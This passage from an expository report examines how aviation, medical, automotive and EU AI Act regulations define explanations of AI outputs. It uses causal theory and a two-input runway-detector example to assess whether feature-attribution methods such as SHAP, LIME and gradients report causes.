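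TS 6254 separates explainability from transparency, whereas the medical regulators treat explainability as an optional part of transparency. They advise sharing a device's logic when it is available and easy to understand, but the logic of a large network is often neither. Manufacturers can still disclose the other items on the list: known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals, groups of patients that the data represent poorly, and circumstances in which the device's inputs will not match the data used to develop it. If a manufacturer disclosed how many of its training images show a chest drain, an alert radiologist would have a fair chance of guessing the problem without an explanation of the network. The regulators present all of this as considerations rather than rules.

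FDA went into more detail in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft defines transparency as communicating relevant performance and design information in a way that people "can understand and act on". According to the draft, transparency matters especially for AI because many models are opaque and because they may rely on correlations that do not correspond to plausible biological mechanisms. The second reason raises a distinction, missing from the other texts, between causes of the network's output and causes of the disease. The tube can be a cause of the output without being a cause of the disease. Someone who asks for "the cause" of a diagnosis may mean what changed the network's answer or what is wrong with the patient, and a device is only working as intended when the two are connected.

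In the draft, the FDA accepts that explanation tools can make a model more transparent and raise users' confidence, but warns that they "could also significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design and validate them well for the people who will use them. Manufacturers should therefore test these tools, but the passage does not specify what kind of test to use. A study might show that radiologists read X-rays better with a heatmap on the screen without establishing that the heatmap correctly represents the network. The agency also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so transparency may not be an adequate substitute for a safe design.

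This guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. Finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

In American law, whether software that advises doctors is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether they can check the basis of its recommendations. Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, interprets them. Under the fourth, the software must be intended to let the health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

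To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, what data it relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information, including any missing or corrupted inputs. The agency adds that it helps to see how the logic applied to that patient, for example how the patient's data matched the criteria in a treatment guideline. Most of this is transparency, but when the software follows a published guideline, the match between patient and guideline also causes the recommendation, and a doctor can understand that match.

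Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The guidance allows software that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which increases when people are in a hurry. The same reasoning applies to a pilot preparing to land.

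Any software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, so the chest X-ray network remains a device whether or not it meets the fourth. The one American rule that favours software with a reviewable basis therefore does not apply to image-reading networks, which are the hardest to explain. The rule does not forbid software that nobody can review, but sends it to the regulator, who judges it largely on evidence of performance.

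For generative AI, the agency may rely on performance even more. FDA (2026) invited comments in August 2026 on a discussion paper, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the paper suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Like the certification of doctors, this would assess competence without examining internal mechanisms.

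### Cars: explaining why the vehicle is safe

The two main documents for AI in cars deal mostly with explaining something different. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements the industry's established standards on electronic faults and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety of autonomous products, including driverless cars.

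Both centre on an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. UL 4600 calls this a safety case. A manufacturer might claim that its car detects pedestrians in dark clothing at night, support the claim with track tests and simulations, and name the conditions under which it holds. It would then choose a measurement to monitor in service, such as how often the car detects pedestrians late, and set a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is sound.

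The explanation goes to the assessor and concerns the vehicle's safety. A manufacturer can give it without knowing what in a particular image made the network recognise a pedestrian. Causes still matter, because safety engineers ask what could make a component fail and what would follow. If they suspect that the network relies on the pavement behind the pedestrian, they have to address that in the safety argument. An assessor may also reject a claim about pedestrians in dark clothing without evidence of what the network responds to, though test results may be enough, depending on the claim and the assessor. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an authority requires them.

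### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

One reason the European Commission's *AI Act* gives for having the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone has been treated unfairly. The Act's three main provisions on the subject require something more modest than the causes of a decision.

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (organisations that use a system, such as hospitals) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions for use must be correct and clear, and must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and maintenance. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's capacity to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". "Where applicable" has much the same effect as the medical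 regulators' "when available", since a provider whose system has no such capacity has nothing to describe.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. A radiologist could do all of this knowing only that the network is unreliable on patients without drains. Knowing why it is unreliable would help, but Article 14 does not require it.

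Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation is about the deployer's decision, so a bank could describe how its staff used a credit score without describing how the model produced it. Whether the "main elements" must include why the model gave that score is open to argument.

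A judgment on data protection law suggests how a court might answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered an automated credit check that had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract. The Court held that giving the customer a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that telling her how far the result would have changed with different personal data could be enough. That is a causal explanation, but the Court was interpreting a different law, in a case about credit rather than safety.

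The three articles do not all cover the same systems. The Act recognises two main groups of high-risk AI: listed uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit, and products that already need safety approval, or safety components in them. Articles 13 and 14 apply to both groups in principle. Article 86 applies only to the listed uses, except for safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. A patient could invoke it over a system that sets priorities in emergency care, which is a listed use. If the X-ray network missed a patient's condition, its status as a high-risk medical device would not be enough for the patient to invoke Article 86.

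None of the three articles applies directly to cars or aircraft. The Act affects vehicle approval law only indirectly, as it does aviation law through Article 108. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment, treats machinery similarly. For medical devices, EUbusiness reports a mechanism that can limit the Act's application where medical device law already contains similar requirements for AI. How much of Article 13 will apply to the X-ray network therefore depends partly on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

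The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is less clear when the right in Article 86 applies, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A claimant still has to point to a high-risk system, so the right may be of little use before December 2027.

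### How far the texts ask for causes

The table compares the texts, including EASA's. "Accuracy" refers to whether the explanation has to be true of the system.

| Text | For whom | About what | Are causes mentioned? | Is accuracy required? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Engineers, certifiers, end users, investigators | How the system produces its results | Among the motives, and as one option for end users | Yes, "reliable" | No |
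| ISO/IEC 22989 | People in general | Important factors influencing the results | Implied by "influencing" | Not stated | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Ten kinds of stakeholder | Reasons for the system's behaviour | Yes, with a definition | Not always, since a justification will do | No |
| NIST principles, by Phillips and colleagues | The intended recipient | An output or the system's process | No, but "the reason" is | Yes | No |
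| Principles of FDA, Health Canada and MHRA | Users, patients and others who make decisions about the device | The device, with its logic when available | No | Not stated for the logic | No |
| Draft guidance of FDA, 2025 | Users and other stakeholders | Performance and design | Only biological mechanisms | Tools need validation | No |
| US decision-support criterion | Health professionals | The basis for a recommendation | No | Not stated | Yes, as a condition for exemption |
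| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Safety assessors | Why the vehicle is safe | For failures, not for every output | Evidence must support the argument | Not by themselves |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Capabilities, limits and use of the output | No | Yes, for the instructions | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | Capabilities, limits and output | No | People must be able to interpret outputs correctly | Yes, from the same dates |
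| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Not stated | Yes, for most listed uses |

None of the binding provisions mentions the causes of a model's output. The two ISO/IEC documents and NIST's principles come closest, but all are voluntary. The only one of these that defines a cause allows a manufacturer to explain a decision by reasons the system did not use. NIST's principles are the strictest about accuracy, but they allow an explanation that accurately describes how people built the system.

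Regulators have not necessarily decided against causal explanation. "Logic", "basis" and "reason" are causal words in ordinary speech, and an official could read them that way when a particular product calls for it. Regulators can also ask for more than their definitions require. The FDA reserves the right to request additional information during a review, so an official who suspected that the network relied on the tube could ask the manufacturer to erase it from the images and run the network again. But a manufacturer that preferred not to investigate causes could cite the wording of nearly every text in the table in its defense.

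The qualifications "when available" and "where applicable" suggest that the wording is loose because the drafters wanted the information but doubted that manufacturers had it. The Commission's remark about the AI Act supports this reading. If it is right, the definitions reflect what the drafters thought was possible at the time, and better methods could justify stricter definitions. Those would need to specify how a cause differs from a factor that merely accompanies the output, which the current texts do not do.

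## What would make an explanation causal?

Philosophers and computer scientists distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies an effect by whether changing it changes the effect. A barometer usually falls before a storm because low air pressure leads to both. The falling needle is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm, because pushing the needle down by hand will not bring one on.

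### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

The philosopher James Woodward turned this idea into a full theory in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book treats the possibility of intervention as essential to both causation and explanation. In its simplest form, the theory holds that X causes Y if some intervention that changed X would also change Y, or at least its probability.

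The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention strictly, by four conditions. First, the intervention alone must fix the value of X. Second, it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Third, it must not stem from anything that affects Y by another route. Fourth, it must leave the other causes of Y as they were. A drug trial violates the second condition if patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, whatever the pill contained. An experimenter who checked the air pressure and then set a barometer's needle to match would violate the third, because air pressure also affects storms. The needle would still predict storms, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it caused them.

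These conditions use causal language, so they cannot define causation in simpler terms, but they can still help people find causes. To find out whether X causes Y, an engineer needs to know what the intervention does to X and to everything else, but does not need to know the answer already.

The interventionist theory also allows absences to be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have kept it alive. Theories that require something physical, such as energy, to pass from cause to effect do not count this as causation. The interventionist theory is more useful for safety work, since accidents often happen because something was missing, such as a warning or a row of lights.

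The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions a mathematical form. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable's value from others. To intervene on X, the analyst replaces the equation for X with a fixed value x and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x. In the barometer example, a storm is likely when the needle is low, but setting the needle low does not change the chance of a storm.

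### A runway detector with two inputs

Suppose a very simple runway detector receives two yes/no inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the painted lines along the runway's edges are visible, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the approach lights are visible. The detector's output, f, is 1 if it reports a runway. Two further variables describe the scene: R is 1 if there is a runway in view, and L is 1 if the airport has switched its lights on. The equations are:

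x₁ = R

x₂ = R × L

f = x₂

The first two equations describe the world, and the last describes what the model learned. In every training image the lights were on, so L was always 1 and the two inputs always agreed. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 training images show a runway. The detector reports a runway in all 600 images with visible edge lines and in none of the others, so x₁ correlates perfectly with the output. An engineer with only these results could easily believe that the detector relies on the lines.

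To check, the engineer replaces x₁ = R with x₁ = 0. The output stays the same on every image, because x₁ does not appear in the equation for f. When the engineer sets x₂ to 0 instead, the detector stops reporting runways.

| | Share of images with a reported runway when the value is 1 | Share when the value is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge lines, observed: P(f = 1 \| x₁) | 1 | 0 |
| Edge lines, set: P(f = 1 \| do(x₁)) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
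| Approach lights, observed: P(f = 1 \| x₂) | 1 | 0 |
| Approach lights, set: P(f = 1 \| do(x₂)) | 1 | 0 |

The edge lines are like the barometer, because a runway brings both the lines and the lights into view, just as low pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm. Some methods that score each input's contribution, including some based on Shapley values, would still attribute part of the output to the lines.

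A causal explanation also has to show how the result would have differed in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them. "The detector found the runway because it saw the edge lines" fails for the same reason if the detector would have found the runway without them.

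### Three levels of question

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels, and we can ask all three kinds about the detector. An association question is how likely a detection is when the edge lines are visible. An intervention question is what would happen if airports switched their approach lights off. A counterfactual question concerns one past case: if the detector missed the runway on this approach with the lights off, would it have found the runway with the lights on?

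The last two questions can have different answers. If the airport always switched its lights on, the detector would report a runway in 60% of images, because 60% contain one. For the missed approach, however, the analyst knows that the edge lines were visible and the detector reported nothing, so R must have been 1 and L 0. Setting L to 1 while keeping R at 1 gives f = 1, so the detector would certainly have found the runway on that approach if the lights had been on.

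Pearl argues that questions at one level cannot in general be answered with information from a lower level, "regardless of how big the data". A million more images of lit runways would not show whether the detector uses the lines or the lights. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, the ordinary method of training on labelled examples, at the lowest level.

This limits what a detector can learn from its training images, but engineers can still experiment on the detector itself. Pearl points out that nobody can go back to a patient who took a drug and see what would have happened without it. Engineers can do almost exactly that with a frozen model by loading the recorded input, changing one value, and running the model again. In medicine and law, where experiments are often impossible, people sometimes have to judge an observed association by signs such as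 whether the supposed cause came first. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes this approach as informal. An applicant with a working copy of the model has less reason to rely on such signs alone.

### Inputs the detector has never seen

Separating the effects of the lines and the lights requires testing the detector on an input in which they disagree. The training data contain no such input, so four of the 16 possible rules for turning two yes/no inputs into one yes/no output fit the data perfectly.

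| Lines (x₁) | Lights (x₂) | In training? | Lights only | Lines only | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tests drawn from the same collection of images cannot distinguish these rules. The model's response to an unlit runway with visible lines would rule out two of them, and its response to lights without lines would be needed to decide between the rest. Nothing in the training data favoured one answer over another in these two cases, so the model's behaviour there is a by-product of the training algorithm.

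With two inputs, the engineer can type in a 1 and a 0. A camera image is harder, because the engineer has to remove the lines without changing anything else. If the editing leaves a smudge and the network responds to it, the engineer would wrongly attribute the change in output to the missing lines, just as someone could credit the drug when the patients recovered because a doctor gave them a pill.

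Even a perfect edit may produce a scene that could never occur. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. On one view, the analyst may set a variable to any value and work out what follows. On another, the intervention must be possible in some sense, though not necessarily in practice. *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides. There may be no physical way to change the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way, but physicists can still use Newton's theory to calculate the result. A network likewise returns an output for any image, so the engineer always gets an answer, but it may be about a situation that no aircraft will ever meet.

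*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) raises the related problem that counterfactual analysis often extends beyond the observed data and so requires stronger assumptions. Most causal relationships also hold only within limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. The ODD sets similar limits on claims about a detector. An engineer who shows that the lights cause detections in clear weather does not yet have evidence about fog.

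The ODD may even exclude the test that would identify the cause. Suppose it includes only lit runways. The applicant could argue that testing on an unlit runway is irrelevant, since lines and lights always appear together inside the ODD and any of the four rules would work there. That is fair as a point about the detector's performance, but a power cut can take a flight out of the ODD within a second, and what happens next depends on which rule the model learned. It seems reasonable for a certifier to ask for the test, as long as nobody counts a failure on it as a failure inside the ODD.

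### The cause of a single output

An investigator usually wants the cause of one event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this actual causality, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The simplest test comes from law and says that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. On the unlit approach, the detector would have found the runway if there had been lights, so their absence caused the miss.

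The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the detector had learned that either lines or lights were enough, and the runway had both. Removing only one would not have changed the output, so the test finds no cause. Halpern's example is a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started alone.

The Halpern-Pearl definition deals with such cases by adding to the test. The cause and the effect must both have happened. Changing the cause must remove the effect, though the analyst may hold some other variables fixed when making the change. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, since otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would be a cause of the fire. Versions of the definition differ in the values they allow for the variables held fixed. The original 2001 version lets the analyst suppose that the lines were absent. The lights then make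 the difference, so they count as a cause, and the lines count as one by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 version allows only the values that the other variables actually had, so the lines and the lights are a cause together, and each is only part of that cause.

Aircraft often carry backup systems, which create another difficulty. Suppose a second detector takes over only if the first reports nothing, and on one landing approach the first detector finds the runway. If the first had failed, the second would have found the runway instead, so the simple test implies that the first did not cause the report. Halpern, who uses the example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, solves this by holding fixed what actually happened, which here includes the second detector's silence. If the first detector had failed and the second had still stayed silent, there would have been no report, so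 the first detector was the cause.

Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to prove any such definition right. The answer also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, note that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one, and Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), ask what makes a model appropriate. This problem is easy to miss in the two-input detector because its variables are already named. With a camera image, somebody must first decide which pixels count as "the lights". If a standard required "the cause" of an output without fixing a definition and a set of variables, two competent analysts could give different answers from the same recording.

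### Causes in the input, the world and the training

People who ask for the cause of a detector's output may be asking about three different things.

They may want to know what in the input caused the output. Here, the lights did, as the intervention on x₂ showed. Engineers can also intervene on a neuron inside a network.

Or they may want to know which fact about the world makes the output correct. That fact is the presence of a runway, R, and finding it requires comparing the model with the world, because studying the model alone can't reveal it. When the lights are off, R is 1 and f is 0, so the detector is wrong even though it is doing what it learned to do.

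They may also be asking what in the training made the model behave this way. It behaved this way because the training images included no unlit runways, which engineers can confirm by adding some, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changes. With those images included, only two of the four rules still fit, "lines only" and "either is enough". In the equations, lights never appear without lines, so both rules are always right. Engineers could therefore fix the fault without knowing which of the two the new model had learned, although the rules would give different answers if snow covered the lines.

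A certifier mainly needs to know whether the input features that drive the detector's output correlate with the presence of a runway throughout the ODD. This requires knowing which features drive the output in general, as well as a good knowledge of airports. An engineer repairing the detector needs to know what in its training caused the behavior. An investigator first needs to know what in the input caused the output on one particular approach, and needs the cause in training only to recommend how to prevent another accident.

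If an applicant only had to name causes in the input, as in EASA's table of motives, they could truthfully answer "the approach lights" and leave the certifier to notice that some runways don't have them.

### What people expect from an explanation

An explanation may identify a correct cause and still not satisfy the person who asked for it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and argued that most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations rather than on this research.

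One of Miller's main findings is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. An investigator might ask why the detector missed the runway tonight when it found the same runway last night. The camera, the weights and the edge lines were the same on both nights, so the difference in the lights explains the miss. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that builds on Miller's survey, adds that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only has to find the difference between the two cases. This is encouraging for neural networks, because a complete list of causes would include millions of weights.

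People also rarely want every cause, and select one or two from a very large number. According to Miller, cognitive biases influence the choice, so an explanation can satisfy people and still leave out the cause that matters most for safety.

Miller also found that people get less from probabilities than from causes. Telling the investigator that the detector misses most unlit runways does not explain this miss unless the investigator also learns why it misses them. Probabilities can still be useful to a pilot, who has to decide whether to continue the approach and can do so without understanding the detector.

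A good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, build this into their definition and give the example of a man with lung cancer who used to work with asbestos. A good explanation of his cancer supplies whichever fact the listener lacks, either that he worked with asbestos or that asbestos fibres cause cancer. In the same way, an investigator who knows that the lights were off needs to learn that the detector depends on them, while the engineer who already knows this needs to learn that the lights were off.

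Miller's survey is mainly about everyday explanations of particular events, so it fits the pilot and the investigator better than the certifier. Miller sorts questions by the reasoning they require and puts "how" questions at Pearl's level of intervention, because answering them means finding the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. By this classification, the "how" in EASA's definition would require identifying causes, though there is no sign that EASA meant it that way.

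### Explanations that do not name a cause

Some good explanations do not mention causes. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses the example of 23 strawberries, which nobody can divide evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Facts about the children or the strawberries would add nothing to this explanation. An applicant may likewise wonder why thousands of successful tests failed to reveal that the detector depends on the lights. The best explanation is that four rules give identical answers on every image in the collection. This mathematical fact does not cause any output, but the applicant can learn from it which two kinds of image to add.

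The philosopher Michael Strevens disputes that such explanations are non-causal, arguing that the mathematics only represents facts about causes. Philosophers also disagree about whether an explanation is causal when it shows why many different paths lead to the same result. Suppose engineers train the detector ten times from different starting weights, and it learns to use the lights each time. They could explain this by showing that the lights are the easiest feature to learn from those images, without following any run in detail. Elliott Sober would probably call this explanation non-causal because it does not trace what happened in any one run. Woodward would call it causal if changing the images would change the result.

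For certification, the dispute over computational explanations matters more. These explanations describe how a system turns inputs into outputs without describing its parts. Some philosophers regard them as sketches that need the details of the mechanism filled in. On the interventionist theory, they are already causal explanations if they correctly describe how changing the input changes the output. An applicant who had tested the detector with the lines and the lights separately could then claim to have given a causal explanation, even if nobody had looked inside the network.

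## Do feature-attribution methods report causes?

A feature-attribution method gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to an output. Most of these methods change the input and record how the output changes, or calculate the effect of such a change. This resembles the interventions a causal explanation needs, but the methods differ in what they change and how they combine the results, and a part of the input with a high score is not always a cause of the output.

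EASA and Daedalean surveyed the methods in their joint project on a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes gradient maps, occlusion and LIME in some detail. It lists SHAP only briefly and does not describe counterfactual examples.

### How the methods arrive at a score

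A saliency map is a picture in which brightness marks the pixels that matter to the network. The simplest kind uses the gradient. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast the network's "runway" score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

score of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A pixel's gradient is causal in a narrow sense, because it measures the effect of a tiny change to that pixel with the others held fixed. It can mislead about larger changes. Suppose the detector's score rises as the approach lights get brighter and then levels off. On a clear night, the gradient at the lights would be zero, although removing them would prevent the detection.

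Integrated gradients, a variant, starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients as the real image gradually replaces it. Another variant, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

Occlusion is cruder and easier to understand. Cima and colleagues slid a plain rectangle over a picture of a helicopter and recorded how much the network's confidence fell at each position. This is a real intervention, but, as with a badly edited image, the network may be responding to the rectangle itself rather than to the loss of what it covers.

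LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the network with a simple formula that only has to hold near one image. The program divides the picture into patches, greys out random sets of them, and runs the network on each altered version. It then looks for the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g imitates the network f near the original image, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. Usually g is a weighted sum, and the weight of each patch is its score. LIME intervenes on the patches, but the weights describe g, which may imitate f poorly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the many versions of LIME, found no agreed standard for evaluating them. Researchers often compare a new version only with the original.

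A counterfactual example is an altered input that gets a different output. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make one for a network that steers a car. The method sets a target that differs from the network's steering value by 0.1, then adjusts the pixels in 80 steps to approach it, with penalties for large or ragged changes. Among the versions that achieve at least 80% of the requested change in steering, it keeps the one closest to the original. The pixels that had to change form the map.

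Of all these methods, searching for the smallest input change that alters the output comes closest to identifying which features would have changed the output had they been different. However, that change may be a scatter of faint dots that no camera would produce, and starting the search elsewhere or using a different penalty may produce different dots. Safaei and colleagues call their maps a "diagnostic approximation" and do not claim to have recovered a full causal model.

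### Two sets of Shapley values for one detector

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. The program adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every order in which it could have added them. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the score of the first input is

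φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(2)]

where v is the expected output when the program knows only the inputs in brackets. But the model cannot run with an input missing, so the program has to fill the gap with something, and the scores depend on how it does so.

The two-input runway detector uses only the approach lights, so f = x₂. In the data, the edge lines (x₁) and the lights (x₂) always agree. To keep the numbers round, suppose half the images show a runway, instead of the earlier 60%, so the average output is 0.5. For an image with both lines and lights, the output is 1, and the difference of 0.5 is left to divide between the two inputs.

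| | Missing input filled in from the observed correlation | Missing input set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(lines) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(lights) | 1 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the lines | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score of the lights | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The columns differ only in v(lines). In the first, the program fills in x₂ = 1 because the lights are visible wherever the lines are, so the detector reports a runway. In the second, it sets the lines to 1 but draws the value for the lights from all the images, so the detector reports a runway half the time, the same rate as when the value for the lines is unknown.

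Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same example with the names of the inputs swapped. They trace the discrepancy to a confusion between seeing a value, P(Y | X = x), and setting it, P(Y | do(X = x)). Lines and lights may be tied together in the world, but the computer holds them as two separate numbers, and an engineer can type in any combination. Janzing and colleagues argue that the attribution program should set these numbers by intervention because they cause the output. SHAP's inventors had proposed the correlation version in theory and used the interventional version as an approximation because it was easier to compute. The argument implies that they should have proposed the interventional version in the first place.

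A certifier who sees scores of 0 and 0.5 learns that the lights drive this output, and can ask which airports switch theirs off. Scores of 0.25 and 0.25 correctly describe the data, where visible lines do predict a detection, but a certifier who read them as causes would wrongly think that the lines offered some protection if the lights failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore endorses the rule that anyone who presents Shapley scores should name the version. If a manufacturer writes only "SHAP" in its evidence, the certifier cannot interpret the numbers.

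Both versions have drawbacks. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the correlation version needs an additional model of how the inputs are related, while the intervention version runs the network on unrealistic inputs. In the table, v(lines) = 0.5 comes partly from running the detector on a runway with visible lines but no lights, a combination that never appeared in the training data.

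Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that Janzing and colleagues ignore causes in the world. Heskes and colleagues would intervene on the world and let the effects reach the other inputs. For the lines and lights, the scores are still 0 and 0.5, because painting over the lines would not switch off the lights. The scores change if the first input is instead darkness, and the airport turns its lights on whenever it is dark. The detector still uses only the lights, but darkness now causes them, so this method gives darkness a score of 0.25, or the full 0.5 if the program always adds causes before their effects.

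The detector's formula is the same in all these cases. Causal Shapley values might suit an investigator who wants to trace an accident to events at the airport, but they could mislead a certifier into thinking that the network measures darkness. They also require a causal diagram of the inputs, which nobody has for the pixels of a camera image.

### The same scores for detectors that behave differently

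Intervening on the inputs also does not establish whether attribution scores report causes, because the same calculation gives scores for each of the four rules that fit the detector's training data.

| Rule the detector learned | Scores from correlation (lines, lights) | Scores by intervention (lines, lights) | Finds an unlit runway with visible lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights only | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 | No |
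| Lines only | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | Yes |
| Both needed | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | No |
| Either is enough | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Yes |

The correlation scores are identical for all four rules because the rules agree on every image in the data. The intervention scores distinguish "lights only" and "lines only", but they are the same for "both needed" and "either is enough". If a power cut puts out the lights, the "both needed" detector misses the runway, while the "either is enough" detector still finds it. The program ran both detectors on images where their outputs differ, but averaging the results removed the difference.

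LIME can also fail to show whether lines and lights are both needed or either is enough. If it counts all four combinations of lines and lights equally, it gives each a weight of 0.5 under both rules. If it ignores the combination furthest from the original, with both greyed out, the weights become 1 and 1 for "both needed" and 0 and 0 for "either is enough". Cima and colleagues call the choice of neighbourhood "delicate", and in this example it determines whether the explanation distinguishes the two rules.

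Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, such as the average. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

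The theorem concerns someone who has only the scores and wants to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near a given input, for instance that it responds to the lights or that it ignores them. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when one account or the other is true, each taken for the worst case among all the models in question. For any family of models about as rich as ordinary neural networks,

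specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Using an attribution score to infer how a network behaves near an image is no more reliable than flipping a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that for any local behaviour and any score, some network has both. Because the score also depends on the baseline, a designer can keep the network's behaviour near the image fixed and change its behaviour far away until it produces the desired score.

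A worst case over all possible networks might not matter for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks for each. They took 20 test examples per data set, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

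The image experiments tested single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, but a certifier of a landing system would care about a whole row of lights. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how badly the methods would perform on a region of that size in a trained landing system.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. Their example is a watermark that covers ten pixels. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, without flagging any that don't. Running a frozen model 20,000 times is manageable in a laboratory, but the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, and the engineer has to know which ten pixels to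 suspect.

### Maps that ignore the network

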